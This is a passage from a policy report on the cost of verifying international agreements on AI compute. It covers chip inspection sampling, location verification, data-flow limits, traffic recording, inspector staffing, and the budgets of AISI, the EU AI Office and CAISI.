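The number of checks needed depends heavily on the size of the violation, which in turn depends on the rule. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations in a year. A violator would need about 8,000 of them running for a year to reach a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, close to the 10,000 in the table. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take only about 800, and inspectors would need more than ten times as many checks to find them. If the violation were a missing group of 16 chips, the threshold in the draft superintelligence treaty, inspectors would need 2.9 million checks by the same formula, so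 it might be simpler to monitor every chip electronically.

Inspectors could visit more often without doing more checks in total. A training run that would take a year on 10,000 chips would need 120,000 chips to finish in a month. Inspectors who came monthly would be looking for a group of chips 12 times as large, so each round could involve a twelfth as many checks. They would have to travel much more, though.

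The count of 20 million is uncertain because it may be in "H100-equivalents", which express the computing power of all AI chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI often measures the world's stock in this unit. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the data to 8 January 2026. Inspectors have to find physical chips, and the number of those can be very different. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists about 416,000 of Google's TPU v5e chips, which had the computing power of only 83,000 H100s. For newer chips, H100-equivalents can overstate the number of physical chips, since a single chip can be worth several H100s.

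Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It doesn't subtract retired chips, and it leaves out smaller manufacturers. These errors hardly matter for planning inspections, because the number of checks is proportional to the number of chips. If there were 30 million chips, inspectors would need 6,900 checks instead of 4,600.

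Growth in the number of chips matters more. Satariano and colleagues report that the total is on course to double about every nine months and reach 200 million by the end of 2028. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown at about the same rate since 2024. If the number of chips kept doubling at that rate, it would reach Baker's 2.5 billion in late 2031, so his "very conservative" assumption would hold for about five years.

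Better algorithms could make the workload grow even faster. If inspectors wanted to catch any system above a fixed level of capability, M would fall by two-thirds each year, according to the estimate cited in the draft superintelligence treaty, while N grew two and a half times. The number of checks would multiply by about seven or eight each year, from 4,600 to roughly 260,000 after two years. But governments might care only about the most advanced systems of the day. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that developers with the most computing power may continue to have the most capable systems. If a rule covered only the most capable systems, M could rise along with N, and the number of checks would stay about the same.

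### What sampling misses

Inspectors can't pick a chip that isn't on the inventory. If manufacturers registered every chip before it left the factory, a chip at a secret site would be missing from its declared site, and random checks could find the gap. But about 20 million chips are already in use, and a cheating government could leave some of them out of its first declaration. It could also smuggle chips in or make its own.

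Finding undeclared data centres requires other methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for their heat in infrared satellite images, measuring electricity use, and searching customs and banking records for large purchases of hardware. It also describes how a government might evade detection by putting the data centre underground, pumping the heat into a lake, hiding the electricity use by building next to a power station, and buying hardware through shell companies.

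Violations may be harder to hide from employees than from inspectors. The United States pays people who report securities fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties, and in one 2016 case three whistleblowers received $83 million out of a $415 million settlement. An AI regime could similarly pay informants out of fines, which would cost its regular budget little. The awards would attract fewer informants in a country that punished informants severely.

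Inspectors could also miss chips that are misused without leaving their racks, because a check that only confirms a chip's identity would pass all of them. Wasil and colleagues conclude that inspections of data centres could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. Most chips in use today have no tamper-proof log designed for this purpose, so quarterly visits could begin before anyone had the equipment to detect the violation that thresholds are meant to prevent. Until such logs were in place, inspectors would mostly be confirming that chips hadn't moved.

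Innocent errors in the inventory could also outnumber the real violations. When inspectors make 4,600 checks among 20 million chips, 10,000 of which are missing, they can expect to detect only two or three of the missing chips. If owners had also recorded one chip in a thousand wrongly, because someone replaced a faulty chip or moved a server, the inspectors would find another four or five discrepancies with harmless explanations, and they would have to investigate every discrepancy. The formula includes the checks but not these investigations, which could take much more time.

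### How many sites

Baker expects inspectors to have relatively few sites to visit, because training the most advanced models requires so many chips. In 2023, he noted, the world's 500th most powerful computing site had 0.16 per cent of the capacity of the most powerful. If only the largest sites could train a dangerous model, inspectors could ignore nearly all the others.

Scher and Thiergart warn that this may not last. Developers can already divide a training run between data centres, as Google did with its Gemini Ultra model. A government that needed 100,000 H100s for a forbidden run could spread them over 20 sites with 5,000 each. They suggest that a state determined to cheat could easily afford this, even if it cost 30 per cent more than using one site. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to stand out in a search for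 secret data centres.

Inspectors would need about 460 random checks to detect misuse of 100,000 chips among 20 million, whether the misused chips were in one building or 20. But they would have to include small data centres in the inventory and travel to them. If the 20 million chips were spread evenly over 500 sites, inspectors making 460 random checks would have to visit about 300 sites and look at one or two chips in each. They would spend most of their time travelling and getting through security.

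Scher and Thiergart give 50 sites as an example of a favourable outcome, in which inspectors need to monitor only the world's largest data centres. They think it more likely that a treaty would eventually have to cover much more. They cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Many of these probably contained few or no AI chips, because more than 80 per cent of the electricity that data centres used at the time went on work other than AI. But the estimate would exclude smaller sites, such as the 6-megawatt one in their own example.

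The number of chips also limits how many sites inspectors would need to cover. Twenty million chips can fill at most 4,000 sites with 5,000 or more chips each, and the true number must be much lower because the largest data centres hold far more than 5,000. If inspectors had to cover groups of 1,000 chips, the limit would be 20,000 sites.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips from the factory rather than search for data centres, since fewer than 20 factories are essential to making them. That seems better against a determined state, though inspectors still have to visit the chips wherever they end up. Governments could reduce the travelling by adopting Baker's licensing idea and requiring small owners to move their chips into a few large centres. Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives for this. Universities and small companies would then bear some of the cost through moving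 expenses, and would lose control over their own machines.

### Illustration A: four visits a year

Suppose that inspectors visit each of 500 sites four times a year. At €57,000 a visit, which is the IAEA's verification budget divided by its field verifications, the cost is:

500 × 4 × €57,000 = €114 million a year

That is two-thirds of what the IAEA spends on verification from its regular budget. It also falls within Curl's range of $50–500 million for a body that enforces standards. At the OPCW's average of €139,000 per visit, the total would be €278 million.

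Checking 100 chips at each site would mean 50,000 checks a round. If the sites were all about the same size, that would give inspectors a 90 per cent chance of detecting the removal of about 920 chips anywhere in the world. The IAEA's inspectors spend an average of nearly five working days on each verification. At that pace, a chip inspector would have to check about 20 chips a day, which should leave enough time to read serial numbers but might not leave enough to find skilled tampering.

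Inspections would still be about three months apart. PaLM's training run took two months, so a violator could complete a similar run between inspections. Unannounced visits would make this riskier, but only if the inspectors could tell what the chips were doing.

### Illustration B: inspectors on site day and night

Now suppose that each site has two inspectors on duty at all times. Two posts take 17,520 working hours a year to fill. A full-time employee works about 1,750 hours after holidays, sickness and training, so each site needs ten people. At the IAEA's average of €130,000 per employee, the salaries and benefits for 500 sites come to:

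500 × 10 × €130,000 = €650 million a year

The 5,000 inspectors would be twice as many people as the whole IAEA employs. They would also need managers, equipment and offices. If salaries made up 74 per cent of the total cost, as they do at the IAEA, the inspectorate would need about €880 million a year. That is more than five times what the IAEA spends on verification, but only slightly over a thousandth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

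Two people on duty may be too few for a building with 100,000 chips and several entrances. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants to check the vehicles leaving it. Thirty people at each of 500 data centres would cost €1.95 billion in salaries. A permanent post makes more sense at a chip factory, where inspectors can count the chips before they are dispersed. Ten people at each of 20 factories would cost €26 million in salaries.

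Recruiting inspectors could be as difficult as funding them. The IAEA's average cost per employee covers clerks as well as scientists, and people who understand AI hardware can earn much more in industry. If the average rose to €200,000, the 5,000 inspectors would cost €1 billion.

The number of sites changes both illustrations far more than any of these adjustments.

| Sites | Which sites these might be | A: four visits a year | B: two constant posts, salaries only |
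|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | The largest data centres | €11 million | €65 million |
| 500 | As many as had over 10 megawatts in 2023 | €114 million | €650 million |
| 4,000 | The most that could each hold 5,000 chips today | €912 million | €5.2 billion |

The €11 million figure is almost certainly too low and the €912 million figure probably too high, because an agency's fixed costs don't rise in proportion to the number of visits. At the OPCW's average cost per visit, the 200 visits to 50 sites would cost €28 million. Monitoring devices could replace many of the people in illustration B, though someone would have to pay for the devices and check that they still worked.

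### What interruptions would cost

Inspections also cost money when equipment has to stop. For nuclear power, Baker starts from electricity sales worth 0.4 per cent of world output and assumes that the average facility loses two days of production a year to inspections:

0.4% × 2/365 ≈ 0.002% of world output

For AI he assumes that a violation takes 10,000 chips, so inspectors have to examine 0.023 per cent of all chips each year. He also assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day, because chips work in groups. Finally, he supposes that AI chips produce the whole of world output:

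0.023% × 100/365 ≈ 0.006% of world output

Both results follow from his assumptions. If world output is about $120 trillion a year, interruptions would cost roughly $7 billion for AI and $2.4 billion for nuclear power. The nuclear figure may be too high, since operators can schedule inspections during refuelling shutdowns.

The AI figure is a ceiling, because AI chips produce far less than all of world output today. A more realistic estimate starts with the price of the chips. Epoch AI puts an H100 at $25,000 and separately estimates that Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years, so a day's use of one costs between $11 and $23. With 20 million chips in the world, 4,600 checks that each stopped 100 chips for a day would waste 460,000 chip-days, worth $5–11 million. Stopping all 20 million chips for an hour would waste about $10–19 million.

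Those sums leave out the servers, buildings and staff that would stand idle, and the profit companies expect to make above their costs. Even if the true loss were ten times as large, it would be around $100 million a year for the 4,600 checks, about the same as the cost of the inspectors in illustration A. The loss could be greater if stopping a chip halted a training run across a whole data centre, but developers regularly save their progress and can restart from the last save.

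Stopping a chip factory would be much more expensive. Baker assumes that inspectors could verify a factory's output without interrupting production, for example by monitoring what goes into and comes out of its machines, and he warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold about $17 billion of H100 and closely related H200 chips in the last three months of 2024. Losing one day's output would have cost up to $185 million in sales, more than the cost of a year of visits to 500 data centres in illustration A.

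## Engineering estimates for monitoring equipment

Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing, so an inspectorate would need monitoring equipment or much deeper access to data centres. Little of the equipment exists in a form that rival governments would trust. Most published cost figures are engineers' estimates or targets, and few are based on working prototypes.

Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how long each option would take to get ready and rates its feasibility.

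| Option | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years |
| Limits on data flow, using networking equipment | High | 1–2 years |
| Location checks by signal delay | High | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips, including seals and video | High | 1–5 years |
| Re-running samples of chip activity | Medium | 1–5 years |
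| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Secure add-on processors | Medium | 2–5 years |

They published these estimates in November 2024, but the times are durations, so they start only when somebody funds the work.

### Locating chips by signal delay

Advanced AI chips carry a unique cryptographic key that can prove their identity. In a location check, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

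maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must therefore be within 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes and network equipment adds delay.

Combining measurements from several landmarks gives a better estimate of a chip's location, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding satellite links for chips near a sensitive border. The estimate is still typically precise only to the country level, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). This protects the owner's privacy, but an inspector couldn't use it to find the right building.

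Chip location verification is the cheapest option by far. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that developing the firmware, the basic software built into a chip, would cost under $1 million and that landmark servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. The annual figure assumes 100–500 servers at about $25,000 each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Spread over the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, the servers would cost 13–63 cents per chip per year.

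The figures are based on research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. IAPS's own summary, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, gives a lower estimate, saying that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That would pay for only 40 servers at $25,000 each for one year, so the lower estimate must be based on a much smaller network or much cheaper servers. Both amounts are tiny compared with the price of the chips.

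Engineers have already made a rudimentary version of location verification work on Nvidia's H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing its own version, due first on its newer Blackwell chips. James Petrie, a compute security expert and former Intel firmware engineer, says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the update would not take Nvidia much work. According to an IAPS estimate cited by Transformer, a rollout could take as little as six months, while sceptics point out that major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the chips already in use are secure enough or manufacturers have to redesign them.

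The main doubt is about security. A determined owner could interfere with the timing, and someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel instead propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

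A chip also has to be switched on and connected to a network to reply, so the method can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse. If a chip is in the wrong place, the system only reports it. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes hardware that could also act against the chip, notes that ping-based schemes leave enforcement to exporters, regulators or inspectors. The $12.5 million doesn't include their time.

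### Limiting the flow of data

Developers usually train a large model by dividing the data among many groups of chips. At each step, every group calculates corrections to the model, sends them out, and receives the average across all groups. Each set of corrections is about as large as the model. A group that is only answering users' questions (inference) has to send and receive little more than text.

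Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent large training runs. Operators would group chips into "pods" of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing anyone's code or data.

They illustrate the idea with Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion adjustable numbers, each taking up two bytes, so a full set of corrections is about 810 gigabytes. Each training step lasted 6.2 seconds:

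810 gigabytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

A pod of the same size processing text would need only about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less than for training. Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, and Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, which would lower the training requirement to about 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, which is enough for processing text but would make even this more efficient training about 100 times slower.

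The limit would cause problems for ordinary users too, because loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days. The equipment would therefore need a switch that occasionally allowed full speed, perhaps every 48 hours. Cameras and occasional visits would confirm that the operator used the switch only as agreed.

Images are a bigger problem. At 125 kilobytes per second, a one-megabyte image takes eight seconds to leave the pod. A pod of 128 H100s, which costs $3.2 million at $25,000 per chip, could therefore deliver only about 10,800 images a day. Video would be worse. Scher and Thiergart say it may be necessary to block the generation of images and other large outputs, which they admit would be costly. Governments could reduce that cost by reserving some pods for this work and monitoring them more closely. They could also restrict only what leaves a pod, so that models could still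 analyse images that users sent in.

Scher and Thiergart expect the networking equipment to be cheap to develop, because manufacturers could adapt existing products. Inspectors and physical security would probably cost more. Losing image and video services could easily cost more than both, but that depends on how many pods a government exempts.

The numbers would need regular revision because newer chips process text much faster than the ones in this calculation, and training methods keep improving. Developers also increasingly use models to generate training data, which is inference, and the limit would not slow it down.

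### Recording activity and re-running samples

A developer can keep a detailed record of a training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved at various stages. An inspector can then pick a short segment of the run, rerun it from the saved copy at its start and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Checking a few segments takes far less computing than repeating the whole run.

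The data centre also has to account for nearly all its chips' time to show that it hasn't run a forbidden computation. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 8,000 H100s a full year. If a site with 10,000 chips accounts for 98 per cent of their time, the other 2 per cent equals 200 chips running all year, far too few for such a run. But if every site in a country with 5 million chips left the same 2 per cent unaccounted for, the gaps would add up to 100,000 chips running all year, enough for a dozen such runs.

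The records contain valuable secrets, and developers would not hand them over to a rival government. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a way to keep them inside the building. Devices called network taps copy all the data entering or leaving a group of chips. The taps calculate hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data, and send only these to the inspecting government, while the owner stores the data.

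Later, the inspecting government picks some hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching data into isolated computers on site. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the work and report whether it was permitted. There are three sets of them, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspecting government and one by a third party. Nothing leaves the room unless all three sets agree. The room could be as small as three server racks.

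*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of the recording device in a few months, with little spending on parts. Five engineers working for six months at $300,000 a year each would cost $750,000. Equipping a data centre is a much bigger job, because the design is meant to work for sites with 100,000 chips or more, and a single standard connection can carry millions of data packets a second.

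At $50 per terabyte, disks to store a year's text output from 100,000 chips would cost about $2 million, compared with $2.5 billion for the chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a rate of about 1,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second for 16 chips generating text. Chatbot services add around 200 bytes of extra data to each token they send. At those rates, 100,000 chips would produce about 108 terabytes a day, or 39,000 terabytes a year.

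But a data centre also moves files, software and other traffic. Cankaya says his cost estimate for the taps holds only if total traffic is no more than about 100 times the customer traffic. At that ratio, disks to store all the traffic would cost the owner $200 million a year, or 8 per cent of the price of the chips. Researchers have not yet established the mix of traffic that enters and leaves AI data centres, so nobody can say which figure is closer.

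The efficiency losses look manageable. Re-running small random samples uses little computing. An inspector may also want to fill a machine's memory with random data to prove that nothing else is hidden there. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for a whole pod's working memory, and hours if the inspector also fills the built-in disks. A pod that stopped for four hours every month would lose about half a per cent of its computing time.

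Some of the parts already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing network taps for AI data centres and has run early experiments on wiping memory. Nobody has yet built a hard-wired version of the component that would strip hidden messages from the traffic, and the complete system still needs testing against skilled attackers.

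It would also produce false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a hardware fault. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make cheating safe. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

### Secure add-on processors

A small secure processor could sit beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could check what the chip is doing, control which other chips it communicates with, and disable it if somebody breaks the enclosure. Researchers call this design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Governments could change the rules it enforces by updating the software, without replacing the hardware.

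Unlike a network tap, a secure processor could stop a forbidden computation instead of recording it for later, and could confirm that a chip was in a permitted area without revealing even its approximate location. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if the processors were secure enough, inspectors might not need to know where the chips were at all.

They estimate that adding such processors to existing chips or servers would take one to three years of preparation. Building the functions into new chips would take two to five years, including the time for those chips to replace older ones. Twenty million chips would fill 2.5 million servers of eight chips each. If installation took a technician two hours per server, the work would occupy nearly 2,900 people for a year. At the IAEA's average of €130,000 per employee, that would cost about €370 million, excluding the devices themselves.

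The greatest obstacle is that each government would have to trust that the other had not hidden something in the processor during design or manufacture. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He recommends that researchers give this goal much lower priority. His design uses separate computers that check one another, connected by simple optical parts that both sides can examine under a microscope.

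That is a strong argument against the United States and China relying on these processors in the near future. It matters less among allies or for a government regulating its own companies, but technical standards are lacking there too. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that much of the technology exists but that governments can't require it or write agreements about it until someone defines it precisely.

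### Cameras, seals and returned chips

Cameras and seals can show whether anyone has moved, opened or rewired the chips, and they don't slow the chips down. Operators already have cameras in their data centres, but an inspectorate would probably install its own, or cameras that both sides could check.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that digitally sign their footage, each in view of at least one other so that any tampering would be recorded. The IAEA's specially protected cameras are not on general sale, but the two researchers found a commercial model with some of the necessary security features. They rate remote video as moderately effective and in-person visits as highly effective, mainly because AI can now generate convincing fake video.

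The IAEA's spending gives a rough idea of what monitoring equipment would cost. Its regular budget includes €25 million a year for instruments, and it had 1,563 surveillance cameras in 2018. That comes to about €16,000 a year per camera, which overstates the cost of a camera because the same money pays for seals, radiation detectors and other equipment. At that rate, 20 cameras would cost €320,000 a year per site, or €160 million a year for 500 sites. Ordinary commercial cameras should be much cheaper, although someone would still have to watch or analyse the footage.

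Avellar and Grunewald also suggest picking chips at random and requiring their owners to send them to a nearby embassy or other office within 24–48 hours. This would show that the chips had not left the country, without an inspector having to travel. Data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing centre found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year, which would mean 90,000 replacements a year among the world's 20 million chips. Checking 4,600 more chips would probably reveal 10,000 missing ones, and would add only about 5 per cent to the work of replacing chips.

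The receiving offices would need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake chips. The staff also could not learn anything from a returned chip about the work it did before the owner removed it.

### What it would cost to equip every chip

Cankaya thinks that governments and companies will accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These figures are targets in a working draft, not manufacturers' prices. For an H100 at $25,000, the limits would be $2,500 and $250 per chip.

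Purchase price: 20 million chips × $25,000 = $500 billion

Monitoring at 1 per cent: 20 million chips × $250 = $5 billion

Monitoring at 10 per cent: 20 million chips × $2,500 = $50 billion

The example treats every chip as an H100 and leaves out the chips' servers and networks. Including these would raise the hardware cost and therefore the allowance. The lower total is more than 20 times the IAEA's annual spending on verification, but less than 1 per cent of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026.

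The cost would keep rising with the number of chips, which is doubling about every nine months. At that rate, 20 million chips would become roughly 50 million a year later, and equipping the extra 30 million at $250 each would cost another $7.5 billion.

Rules on what people may use AI for could cost even more to enforce. One way to enforce them is with a filter, a smaller AI model that checks the requests a model receives and the answers it gives. Scher and Thiergart think a good filter could use less than 10 per cent as much computing as the model it checks. If half of the world's AI chips were doing inference and filters used 10 per cent as much computing, they would occupy the equivalent of a million chips, worth $25 billion. The additional cost would be lower in practice, because companies already run similar filters to catch misuse. Alternatively, governments could require developers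 to train their models to refuse to help break international agreements. This would add almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but nobody knows how to make such training reliable.

### Using people instead of equipment

Governments that wanted an agreement within a year could not wait for most of this equipment. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors deeper access can often replace it. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, and review developers' code within one or two years.

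Access can also make simple equipment more useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could briefly examine the code while the data centre runs its usual, permitted work and sensors record the chips' power use and network traffic. After the inspectors left, a computer could compare new readings with the recorded ones and alert the inspectors to return if the pattern changed. The sensors would need little new technology, but producing enough of them could take months to years. Inspectors would have to examine the code again whenever the data centre introduced a new kind of work.

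The inspectors would learn secrets worth a great deal to a rival company or government. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live at the site and limit contact with their home country until the information was out of date, which could take from a few months to a couple of years. Few AI specialists would accept that without very high pay. Developers would still have to trust the inspectors, and a leak could cost far more than their salaries.

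Large sites could afford permanent inspectors more easily than small ones. Keeping two people on duty day and night costs about €1.3 million a year in salaries and benefits, whatever the size of the site. Monitoring equipment at $250 per chip would cost $42–83 per chip a year if it lasted as long as the chips, which is three to six years. The two would cost about the same at a site with 18,000 to 36,000 chips, depending on how long the equipment lasts, and equipment would be cheaper at smaller sites.

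A large data centre would probably have to pay for both people on duty and Cankaya's equipment, because each can only partly replace the other. Two people on duty can't tell what a chip is computing unless they can see the code, and the equipment needs cameras, sensors or guards to protect it from tampering.

Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and argue that research now could ease it. That research could be inexpensive by the industry's standards. A hundred specialists for five years at €200,000 a year each would cost €100 million, although prototypes and test facilities would add to that. Cankaya says the field has too few people and no agreed plan, so even with government funding the work could take much longer than the lead times suggest.

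## AI regulators and evaluators already at work: staff, pay and budgets

Governments already employ several hundred people to test advanced AI models or enforce rules on the companies that make them. The budgets for this work are better evidence of what it costs a public body to hire people who understand AI than of what it would cost to inspect data centres, because none of these people travels internationally to count chips.

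### Four bodies and their money

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities and researches ways to make AI safer. The science ministry, DSIT, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26. DSIT plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, a 9 per cent cut, and inflation will reduce its real value further. Curl's comparison used £100 million, but that was the institute's starting money, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

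AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Its 2025/26 allocation works out to £264,000 per employee, though the money also pays for computing and research grants.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It started with €46.5 million. In 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. It seems to have missed that target. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, later told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

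*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the office was adding another 38 people to monitor AI companies at the end of July 2026. That would bring the total to about 180. The trade publication Forkast puts it at about 165 after roughly 40 hires, perhaps because it started from the 2025 headcount. At the IAEA's average of €130,000 per employee, 180 people would cost about €23 million a year.

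The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress told NIST to spend "up to $10,000,000" on it in the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI costs the least to run. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing evidence each year, much as the IPCC does for climate change. Governments asked the UN to support the panel from existing resources, so other budgets and the members' employers bear much of its cost.

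| Body | Latest money | What the figure is | People | Can it compel companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £60 million a year to 2029/30 | Planned allocation | About 250 in 2025 | No |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Starting money | Over 140, with 38 being added | Yes |
| CAISI | $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Ceiling set by Congress | Enough for about 29 at $350,000 each | No |
| UN scientific panel | Mostly within other budgets | No comparable total | 40 part-time experts | No |

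All the sums in the table are plans, ceilings or starting funds, and actual spending could differ.

### How the $84 million estimate for CAISI works

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. It estimated how many staff CAISI would need for each task the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives it, such as testing models for help with biological weapons and tracking Chinese progress, after talking to evaluation organisations and looking at staffing at similar bodies, including AISI.

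The estimate assumes that every employee earns $195,200, the top step of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, based on NIST's ratio of internal operating costs to salaries. The result is about $350,000 per employee.

The think tank published totals for four groups of jobs and percentages for most of the rest. The other amounts are calculated from the $84 million figure.

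| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support staff | about 12.7 |
| Further overhead, at 10 per cent of staff costs | about 6.5 |
| Outside contracts and grants, at 10 per cent of the items above | about 7.1 |
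| Computing, at 8 per cent of the same base | about 5.7 |
| Total | 84 |

At $350,000 per person, the first four items would pay for about 149 people and the fifth for 36 support employees, or one for every four others. The Institute for Progress says it assumed six to ten technical employees for each support employee. Using that ratio would lower the total to $74–79 million. The estimate may also include some overhead twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already covers running costs and the 10 per cent is added on top.

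These discrepancies are small compared with the gap between $84 million and CAISI's current budget. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. It also estimates that a limited version of the center would cost $26 million. That version could run basic tests for the most serious risks but would do little work with industry or other countries.

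The $84 million estimate is close to AISI's annual budget of £60 million (about $80 million). This makes the estimate more believable, but the two figures aren't independent because the think tank used AISI as a model for staffing. The think tank also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the government budget that Britain spends on AISI. That comparison is weak because testing a model doesn't cost more in a country with a bigger government.

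### Whether CAISI's budget has changed

CAISI's budget has probably fallen since the think tank made its estimate. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). That would pay for roughly the limited version. But Congress had not agreed on the 2027 budget by 20 November, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). A stopgap law signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December (Akin, *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming*), and such laws generally hold programmes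 at the previous year's level.

Some members of Congress want to spend much more. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy. Later that month the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Neither bill would provide money by itself, because Congress authorises spending and funds it in separate steps.

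NIST could also move money to CAISI from its other laboratories. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take $69 million, or 8 per cent of NIST's $843.9 million laboratory funding for 2026. But the administration wants to cut that funding to $729.2 million in 2027, and the House's version of the budget would cut it slightly more.

### Pay and recruitment

Most of the $84 million would pay for staff, and the estimate assumes they will accept government salaries. In 2025 the EU AI Office advertised jobs paying between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed. Transformer reports that technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn seven-figure pay packages.

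A government that competed for even a few senior researchers would need a bigger budget. Paying 30 people $1 million each instead of $195,200 would add $24 million a year, more than twice what Congress gave CAISI for 2026. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that the single salary figure it uses is too low for senior technical staff, though it is also too high for administrators.

AISI, a public body, has recruited good people without matching AI companies' pay. It pays more than ordinary civil service rates, hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs, and avoids some of the usual bureaucracy. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. They presumably had reasons other than money, but there may not be enough people like them to staff several large agencies.

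The AI Office has had a harder time recruiting. Its staff must be EU citizens, there is pressure to balance nationalities, and hiring takes so many months that some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Applications to be its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and it had appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford University by the time enforcement began in August 2026. At least two of its employees moved to AISI in 2025.
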